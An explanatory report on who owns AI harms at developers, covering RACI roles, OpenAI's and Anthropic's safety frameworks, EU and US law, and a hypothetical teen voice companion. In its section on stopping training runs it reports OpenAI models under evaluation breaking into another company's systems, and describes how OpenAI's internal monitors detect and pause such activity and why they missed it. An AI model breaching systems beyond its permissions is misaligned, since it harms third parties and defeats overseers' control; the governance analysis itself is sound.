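# Cross-functional safety teams at AI developers: who owns harms, and whether sharing ownership reduces incidents

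## What it means to share ownership of a harm

AI developers, the companies that train AI models and build products on them, divide their staff into functions such as engineering, research, product management, policy, legal and safety. A harm from an AI product seldom results from one function's work alone. An engineer may have written the code that caused it, a researcher may have trained the underlying model, and a product manager may have picked the launch date. Developers try to deal with this through cross-functional safety teams. The term covers standing teams, committees and review processes in which several functions jointly identify, assess or reduce harms. People often call this "shared ownership", which can mean that several people work on a harm, that they have a say in what to do about it, or that they answer for it if it happens.

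Much of this work is called responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies starting from 2018, when, by its account, most technology companies began to engage with the subject. At first, individual advocates did much of the work, often on top of another job. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 practitioners in late 2019, 11 of whom were volunteering their time. Dedicated roles have since become more common, though in a very small company one employee may still do everything.

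A hypothetical developer with a popular chat app plans a voice companion that speaks warmly, remembers earlier conversations and sends a message when the user has been away for a day. Anyone over 13 may use it. Some teenagers could become emotionally dependent on it, talking to it late into the night, seeing less of their friends and feeling distressed when the service is down. This could happen without any single conversation being objectionable, which makes the harm harder to assign than, say, the harm from a model that gives out instructions for making a poison.

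### What each function sees, controls and is rewarded for

Product managers decide what the companion does, who gets it and when it ships. They see usage figures, and companies tend to reward them for growth. Practitioners inside product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to express their work in standard measures such as clicks, user acquisition and churn (the rate at which users leave). A teenager's dependence on the companion counts as success on measures like these.

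Engineers build the app around the model, including the memory, the reminder messages and the age check, and they see faults and response times. Researchers train the model, so they control the training data and the scoring that makes some replies more likely than others, and they mostly see test results. In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) argue that engineers may see their responsibility as the quality and safety of a particular product, while business managers may see theirs as producing good products and revenue. Both can meet their own standard and still leave the teenager's wellbeing to somebody else. Schiff and colleagues call the resulting confusion the "many hands" problem.

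Lawyers advise on existing and planned products and see the company's legal exposure. Their influence is strongest where a law clearly applies. Operations staff handle user reports and moderation, so they may see a harm before anyone else. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a body for people who protect users from abuse online, says in *Key Functions and Roles* that operations staff play a key part in predicting problem areas. They can act on accounts and content but cannot redesign a feature.

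Safety staff test models, measure harms and propose changes. Their work divides roughly by when it happens. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) places responsible AI early, in design and governance, and describes trust and safety as operational work that historically reacted to harm after it occurred but is now moving earlier. There is less agreement on what counts as success for these staff than for a product manager. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said one of their biggest difficulties was the lack of metrics that capture the effect of their work.

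Some developers put several functions into one department. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a Safeguards team that combines policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the rules for using the company's Claude models, tests new models before release and watches for misuse afterwards. Some functions remain separate, though. When the team finds harmful replies, it works with the fine-tuning teams, who shape the model's behaviour through further training.

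### Two kinds of policy staff

The title "policy" covers two different jobs. Some policy staff write rules for how a model behaves and what customers may do with it, while others deal with governments.

OpenAI has both kinds, and it splits the rule-writing further. Its Model Policy team, in the Safety Systems group, designs rules for the model's behaviour, which researchers and engineers build into training and tests. OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager* lists mental health and teen safety among the team's focus areas. A separate Product Policy team writes and enforces the rules for using ChatGPT and the company's other services, according to OpenAI's *Product Policy Research and Advisory Partnerships*. OpenAI's *Global Campaigns and Special Projects Manager, Global Affairs* describes a third team, Global Affairs, which handles relations with governments and regulators.

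A rule-writer for the voice companion would work out whether the model may tell a 14-year-old that it missed them. A colleague in government affairs would explain the company's approach to a regulator, and might warn the product team that a legislature is about to act. Both could be called "policy" in the same meeting, and a product manager who had heard from only one of them might believe they had consulted policy.

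Job titles do little to clarify who owns a harm. TSPA lists "Public Policy Manager" as a typical role in both content policy, which sets rules, and public policy, which deals with governments. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, sorted 79 job postings and 14 interviews into seven occupations. Their "policy analyst" both implements a policy and engages with policymakers.

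The real job closest to the invented case is a youth policy manager role that OpenAI advertised in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Product Policy* (2026), the manager develops standards for young people's access, privacy and wellbeing, and works with eight other functions, from legal to communications, on work including launches and incident response. Teen safety therefore falls to at least two teams at OpenAI, Model Policy and Product Policy, and the advertisements don't make clear whose view would prevail if they disagreed. Advertisements also show only what a company wants from a role, not how much weight colleagues give to the person in it.

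### Doing the work, advising, blocking and answering

Project managers have a standard tool for dividing up tasks, the RACI matrix, which takes its name from four roles:

- The **responsible** person does the work.
- The **accountable** person has the final say and answers for the result.
- **Consulted** people give their opinion, in a two-way exchange.
- **Informed** people hear about progress or the outcome, often only once the work is complete.

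Several people can be responsible for one task, but a common rule allows only one accountable person, because two accountable people could each blame the other. For the decision to launch the voice companion, the product manager and engineers might be responsible and the head of product accountable. They would consult the youth policy manager and a lawyer, and inform government affairs.

The basic version of the matrix has no letter for a veto. Blocking power is the authority to stop or delay a release, and being consulted gives someone only the right to advise against it. One reviewer may be able to hold a launch until engineers fix a fault, while another may be able to stop it unless a superior overrules. Participants in a workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran wanted a stronger veto, held at many levels of a company, that no other consideration could override. A lot of safety work comes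 with no such power. The duties in OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, for instance, include evaluating launches and turning biological risks into product requirements and launch guidance, but no stated right to stop a release. The ethics workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) needed their leaders to give them authority to require changes before launch.

Someone without blocking power can still escalate, which means passing a concern to a person with more authority when those who found it cannot resolve it. Escalation only helps if the person who finally receives the concern can act on it.

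Someone can have the power to prevent a harm without being accountable for it, or be accountable without having that power. A lawyer who could have blocked a companion chatbot on legal grounds is not accountable for a teenager's dependence on it if the launch was lawful. A head of safety might be accountable for young users' wellbeing but unable to stop the launch, in which case the company has arranged for that person to take the blame for someone else's decision.

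### The voice companion from design to complaint

At the design stage, the product manager specifies the warm voice, the memory and the daily message. The youth policy manager advises against sending messages to minors at all. The head of product, who is accountable for the design, settles on no messages after 10 p.m.

A research team tunes a voice model that several of the company's products will share. Adult listeners rate warmer replies higher, so the model becomes warmer. The head of research is accountable for the model's general quality. Nobody is accountable for how that warmth, combined with memory and daily messages, affects a 14-year-old, because the researchers do not run the feature and the product team did not train the model. Practitioners in *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) describe the same uncertainty in real companies, where product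 teams have to build on other teams' models. If a model's images over-represent one group, one practitioner asked, "who owns [this problem], right?"

**Testing.** Safety researchers check the companion against the company's written rules on topics such as self-harm and sexual content, including in long conversations, and it passes. The head of safety is accountable for running the agreed tests properly, and has done so. But dependence builds up over weeks, and each test covers only one conversation.

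A launch review is the set of checks and approvals that a model or feature must pass before release. For example, the head of safety recommends a two-month trial with a small group of teenagers. The lawyer, who can block the launch over a legal breach, finds none. The head of product is accountable for the decision and launches on schedule.

**Monitoring.** Automated classifiers scan conversations for rule violations, and operations staff review what they find. The head of operations is accountable for catching violations, but teenagers' dependence on the product violates no rule, so nobody is accountable for noticing it. The product team sees that teenagers' use is rising and reports this as good news. A developer could perhaps look for dependence by adapting a method Anthropic uses to catch misuse that shows only in aggregate, which summarizes individual interactions and then searches the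 summaries for patterns across an account. But someone would first have to take responsibility for looking.

A mother complains that her 15-year-old son talks to the AI companion until three in the morning and panicked during an outage. The support agent finds no violation and escalates the complaint to the head of operations, who is accountable for a prompt reply and sends one. The head of operations also passes the complaint to the youth policy manager, who can draft a rule but cannot alter the feature. The product team blames the model's warmth, while the researchers blame the daily messages. Although everyone has cooperated, nobody has changed the feature.

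| Step | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Product manager, engineers | Head of product |
| Training | Research team | Head of research for the model in general; **nobody** for its effect on teenagers in this feature |
| Testing | Safety researchers | Head of safety, for running the agreed tests |
| Launch review | Reviewers from safety, policy and legal | Head of product |
| Monitoring | Operations staff, data scientists | Head of operations for rule violations; **nobody** for dependence |
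| Complaint | Support agent | Head of operations, for the reply |

The head of product approved the launch, but that single decision doesn't make them responsible for all of the harm, which grew afterwards. The company could close the gap in monitoring by naming a risk owner, a person accountable for keeping a particular risk within agreed limits. The head of product might, for example, have to keep the share of teenagers with signs of dependence below a set figure, and switch off the daily messages if it rose above that. But the head of product gains from heavy use, and would also be judging whether use was too heavy. The "three lines of defence" model tries to avoid this conflict by separating those who run a risk from those who monitor and audit it.

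### Where each arrangement puts authority

A central team serves the whole company and reports separately from the product groups. In TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, such a team owns the writing and enforcement of rules but only advises on product design. It brings consistency and puts one identifiable person in charge. If colleagues come to see it as the department that says no, they may leave it out of conversations about new features. At the companion's developer, a central team would firmly control what counts as a violation but might not hear about the daily messages until a week before launch.

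Embedded staff work inside a product or research group and report to its head. They would have been present when the product manager first proposed those messages. But the head of the group keeps the authority and also sets their pay and promotion. TSPA warns that this reporting line gives embedded staff an incentive to go along with decisions focused solely on growth and profit. Different groups may also adopt contradictory rules.

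One compromise is to keep the central team and place its representatives in the product groups. Some of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) had tried this by assigning "point people" to product teams, and some had agreed on joint performance targets with those teams. The representatives learn of plans early and still report to a manager outside the product group. The product's own managers keep authority over it unless the company decides otherwise.

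Under the last arrangement, a review committee of senior people from several functions considers launches or difficult cases. Its terms, not its membership, determine whether it can block a release or only advise whoever makes the decision. A committee that approves releases can also blur accountability, since none of the eight people who voted for the companion runs it.

These arrangements overlap in practice, and whom safety staff report to may matter as much as how the team is structured. TSPA suggests that reporting to the chief executive signals that safety is a priority. Under a chief operating officer, safety may lose out when it conflicts with revenue, and under a chief legal officer, the team may focus on compliance and have little direct influence on new products.

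### Collaboration and incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Whether a cross-functional team reduces incidents is a separate question from whether its members collaborate. Collaboration is much easier to measure, since a researcher can count joint reviews or ask staff whether they felt heard. The companion's developer would do well on both measures.

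Incidents are hard to count, partly because better safety arrangements may detect more of them. Suppose 2,000 teenagers become dependent on a company's AI companion, and the company learns of 1% of the cases and records 20 incidents. It then sets up a joint monitoring team. The number of dependent teenagers falls by half, to 1,000, but the company now detects 10% of the cases and records 100 incidents, five times as many as before. If a company instead stopped reading its complaints, its recorded incidents would fall even if harm increased.

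Harms that a team prevents are also hard to count. If the head of safety had secured the two-month trial and the company had then dropped the daily messages, no record would exist of the teenagers who stayed well as a result. Ahlawat and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to show what they prevented even when their work changes a product, and that this makes funding harder to keep. To estimate what a team prevented, a researcher needs a comparison, such as similar products that went through different kinds of review, and few studies have one. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two used controlled experiments.

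## Who advises, who decides and who can stop a release, according to the developers

A developer's safety framework is its published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic each specify in theirs who takes part in that decision and with what authority. These documents are good evidence of what a company has committed to do, but weak evidence of what happens when an adviser objects close to a launch date. For OpenAI, several public decisions in August and September 2026 allow at least a partial comparison of its commitments with its practice.

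### From test results to the chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model creates a danger with no ready precedent, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

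Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model that is good at hacking. Staff first decide which scores would suggest that the model has crossed a capability threshold, then run automated tests. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as having human experts try to misuse the model.

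If the model has crossed the High threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release or ask for more evidence. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or a more limited release.

The group only advises. The final decision on a release belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B of the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person also accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its recommendation.

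In RACI terms, the group is consulted and the chief executive is accountable. This is clearer than a committee vote, but Appendix B sets no conditions on whom the chief executive may designate to make the decision. In principle, it could be the executive whose product is waiting to launch.

The group does decide a few things itself. It approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework applies to a model. This second power may matter more than it seems to, because a model outside the framework doesn't need a Capabilities Report.

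The group's advice may not be fully independent of leadership. Leadership appoints members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who often recommended delaying launches would depend on the people responsible for those launches to be reappointed. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk.

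However, the group's objections may be hard to dismiss because its members are themselves company leaders. OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information. Colleagues could therefore find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

Outsiders can add to the evidence. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion, and OpenAI may bring in other organisations to test a model or its safeguards when it thinks a release warrants it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a November 2026 pilot scheme in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The scheme's protocols cover discussions with employees and how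 disputes are resolved. "Embedded" here means only that the assessors work on site.

### What OpenAI's board can do

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) introduced it as an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at the time were the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony. The company said the committee and the full board would oversee model launches and have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed.

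The people who hold this power to block a release do not report to the chief executive. The wording is slightly different in the following year's Preparedness Framework, where the committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, but the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. It is hard to tell from the two documents whether four committee members could delay a launch on their own or would first have to persuade the rest of the board.

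A board that learns of a problem a week before launch can delay the model with little effect on anyone outside the company. If it reverses the release a month after launch, millions of people may already have used the model, and some may have misused it. The committee therefore depends on hearing about problems early. Under the 2024 arrangements, company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, so much of its information comes from the people whose decisions it oversees. OpenAI also promised the committee regular contact with the company's safety and security teams, which could correct for this.

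Appendix B doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group a right to appeal to the committee when leadership rejects its advice, but it doesn't forbid members from doing so either. A member who took the matter to the board would be bypassing the person who appointed them, with no set procedure to follow.

### Applying the rules to Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and allowed the rest to continue.

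Whether that complied with the framework depends partly on whether the tightened controls counted as meeting the Critical standard, and partly on whether being unable to rule out a Critical capability is enough to trigger the halt. On the second point, OpenAI has said elsewhere that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both questions leave room for judgement, so somebody has to decide whether the rule applies, even though it seems to stop development automatically. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which person or group settled these questions.

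Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training, for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These costly decisions suggest that safety concerns can slow OpenAI down. The company also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, it had expected to do this *before* any model reached the Critical level.

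OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that it was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions. The release was partial, since OpenAI had planned to give a group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work first. Conditions like these are often what a safety adviser can realistically obtain, and a record of approvals and refusals would not show them.

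Later that month, OpenAI delayed its next model because of security concerns that its researchers had raised, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026). This is the clearest public case of a staff concern reaching someone who could hold a release and did. But it is a single case, and concerns that leadership heard and overruled would be much less likely to make the news, so nobody outside the company can work out how often escalation succeeds.

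### Stopping a training run

Developers may need to stop work on a model at points other than its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes managing risk from training to deployment, with containment during research and close monitoring when the company uses a model internally. OpenAI changed to this approach after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into another company's systems.

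The monitoring that OpenAI introduced that summer has an unusually specific rule for when teams should pause an activity. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

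This rule lets working staff block the work, and its default is the reverse of the one for releases. The chief executive can go ahead with a launch even if the Safety Advisory Group objects. Here, uncertainty is enough to stop the work, and staff don't have to persuade a superior first. One gap is that three teams receive the alert, but OpenAI's description doesn't make any one of them responsible for stopping the work.

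OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, though this varies a lot. The company requires it for training and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6-Sol. For Astra, it applies to all tool use.

The monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When safeguards are matched to assessed capability, the people with the authority to stop a model may never receive an alert if evaluation staff rate it too low.

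### OpenAI's second framework and its incident plan

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its obligations under Californian and European law. In its announcement, the company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It also summarises a plan for dealing with incidents, which the older framework lacks.

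The AI Safety Incident Response Plan starts with detection. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, reviews of activity on and off its platforms, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. During triage, staff then assess whether the event qualifies as an AI safety incident, judge its severity and notify the appropriate teams.

Response teams investigate an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and act to contain it if necessary. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and may hold a retrospective to record the lessons. It also checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities, and gathers the information needed to do so by the legal deadline.

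These are sensible steps, and the range of detection channels is wide. But the published summary does not identify who leads a response or who can switch off a model or feature during an investigation. Companies rarely publish their on-call arrangements, so the plan itself may well name these people.

The framework's section on allocating responsibility takes up less than a page. It assigns compliance with the Californian law to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's board oversees the risks for European purposes. The section refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for further detail.

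This division shows regulators which legal entity to pursue, but it does not establish who owns a risk. Suppose that OpenAI's models began to give more help with cyberattacks than the company considers acceptable. The framework makes clear which company would have to answer to California, but not which employee should have noticed the increase or who would have to reverse it.

The section on updating the document does name individual roles. Those who may propose changes include the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel, and the legal function runs the process. Any of these officers could plausibly own one or more of the risks, but a right to propose changes is much less than ownership. The staff behind the titles may also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness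 team*, the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which the company disputes.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic gives one safety role a share in release decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and makes judgement calls on what the policy means.

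Anthropic's main process centers on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models the company has released and some it uses only internally. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with this feedback, so they should see criticism from staff along with the conclusions.

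The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and deployment. If both must agree, the officer can stop a release by withholding approval, a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. The strength of this power depends on what happens if the two disagree and on who appoints and can remove the officer, which the policy's sections on procedures and governance do not explain. If the chief executive could replace the officer at will, the veto would be least reliable when the two disagreed.

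The officer's job is also very broad. The same person carries out the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports that somebody has broken it. Having one person responsible makes it easy to know whom to ask, but it combines work that the three lines of defence model separates, since the officer is in effect both helping to manage the risk and checking how well the company manages it.

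Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors, normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The exception is that both must explicitly approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's model adds little to a danger that other developers' models already pose. They would have to approve it, for example, if Anthropic judged the overall risk from models like its latest one to be high but justified going ahead largely on the ground that three competitors already sold something similar.

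This seems a good place to require a second opinion, because a company under commercial pressure will easily believe the argument that "others are doing it anyway". OpenAI similarly allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it acknowledges the adjustment publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. It does not separately require the board to approve the adjustment.

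According to Anthropic (2026), a revision in April also allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic must commission such a review if a report covers models capable enough to automate AI research and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their findings.

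The timing limits a review's influence. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive and the officer will ordinarily have made their decision by then. A critical review could still embarrass the company or persuade the board to step in. Anthropic says it wants to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

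### Rules that bind the person who decides

A fixed rule can stop a release even when no adviser has the power to. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a strong rule of this kind, in which the company committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out on its own and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

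Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company remains free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. But an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous can no longer point to a commitment that the company must keep or openly abandon, and instead has to persuade the chief executive and the officer that the risks outweigh the benefits.

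A rule forces the company to explain itself, while a judgement call can pass with much less notice. This is true even though Anthropic's old commitment was arguably worth less than it looked, since the company changed it when it became inconvenient. OpenAI's handling of Astra also suggests that a written halt leaves a lot to interpretation.

It therefore also matters who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process. The chief executive, whom the framework is supposed to constrain, therefore makes the final decision unless the board intervenes.

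Anthropic has published a little about how well it followed its own rules. After reviewing the policy's first year, it reported in October 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapses, but it assessed its own compliance and then relaxed the deadline it had missed.

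Anthropic now commits to commissioning an outside review roughly once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed the main procedures but does not judge the results. A company could therefore pass such a review after making a very bad decision, provided the right people made it and followed the steps in order.

### Reporting a breach and contesting a decision

Both companies let employees report that the company has broken its own framework. At OpenAI, anyone may raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework, or about how the company applies it, under its general policy for doing so. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to take corrective action where they prove justified.

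Anthropic's more detailed procedure lets staff report anonymously or by name and choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any that prove justified and involve a material safety risk.

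In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded version of its noncompliance policy, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This probably helps junior employees who aren't sure enough to make an accusation. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 members of staff, which lets them object to risks they might not otherwise know about.

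However, a report of noncompliance is a poor way to contest a bad decision. Suppose an engineer at either company believes the safeguards on a new model are too weak, but everyone has filed the right reports and the chief executive has considered them. No one has broken the policy, so the engineer has no breach to report. The engineer can escalate the concern to a manager or try to interest a board member, but neither company's framework gives staff a right to have the decision reconsidered.

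The table sets out the two decision paths as the companies describe them.

| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses | Evaluation staff; outside testers in some cases | Internal experts |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can block | Chief executive or designee; the board, with its Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive or, apparently, the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust when the case rests largely on other developers' risks |
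| Hears an appeal | No stated right of appeal; the board's committee can review decisions | No stated right of appeal; the board receives reports about breaches of the policy |

### Harms that fall outside the frameworks

Everything so far concerns very large harms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, which includes cases where a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic's policy is about catastrophes such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

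OpenAI tracks a risk under its Preparedness Framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Teenagers' dependence on the voice companion would fall well short of these criteria. It is plausible and perhaps measurable, but it develops slowly, in one teenager at a time, and in most cases could be remedied. The Safety Advisory Group might therefore examine the model's hacking skills in detail without ever having reason to look at the companion's daily messages.

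OpenAI says that it sets a high bar for what its Preparedness Framework covers so that the worst risks receive enough attention, and that it handles lesser harms by other means. In 2025, for example, it moved persuasion out of the framework, and it now relies on its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models behave), bans on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. It also says that it continues to study how its models affect users' emotional well-being. Anthropic addresses concerns outside its scaling policy through its usage policy, which its Safeguards team enforces, and through research on societal effects.

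OpenAI's newer framework includes harmful manipulation, but mainly as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to these risks as exploratory and prefers to handle them by monitoring after release. Monitoring might be the better method for a harm like dependence, which a test before launch would probably miss. But relying on it means nobody has to show that the risk is acceptable before the product reaches teenagers.

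So the frameworks are clearest about who decides on the rarest harms. For everyday harms, outsiders have to rely mostly on job advertisements and team descriptions. The youth policy manager who opposes the companion's daily messages may have a route to someone who can stop a release, but neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework describes one.

The incident plan might offer another route for the mother's complaint about the companion. OpenAI says that it may detect incidents through support tickets, among other sources, and that the plan covers more than the incidents it must report by law. Her complaint would go further if the support agent recognised it as a possible AI safety incident. That depends on the plan's definition of such an incident, which OpenAI has not published.

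## What the law requires about who is responsible

Developers of the most advanced AI models now have legal duties over how they manage severe risks. The European Union's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice details how to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European code describes who should do what inside a company, while the American acts mostly let the developer decide and then require it to follow what it publishes.

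### Four jobs in the European Code

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks that come with the most advanced models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories promise to define responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, which the chapter divides into four jobs.

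| Job | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee or other independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or product, such as a chief risk officer |
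| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines of defence model, with the board above it. The head of research might own the risk that a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks, but also gain from finishing the model quickly, just as the head of product gained from heavy use of the voice companion. The Code still assigns the risk to the head of research, presumably because that person can change the model, and assigns the monitoring to an executive with no such stake.

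The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories promise to go ahead only when they have found the risks acceptable. The Code's provisions on responsibility don't give the monitoring executive a veto over that decision. The table isn't strictly compulsory. A company that follows it is presumed to have met this part of the Code, but another company could try to show that a different structure suits it better. Smaller companies have simpler options, such as giving oversight to one board member.

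Under the Code, boards also oversee whether the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code gives examples of signs of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people actually use, and enough independence for those who assess risks. Because these are only examples, a company could miss one without breaking its promise.

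A signatory has to describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, receives the unredacted framework, while the public may see only a summary. The AI Office may therefore know who owns each risk at OpenAI, even though the company's published Frontier Governance Framework does not name the owners.

### Who has signed, and what signing means

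The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's drafters said they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. Many of the 21 may therefore never need the chapter's provisions on responsibility.

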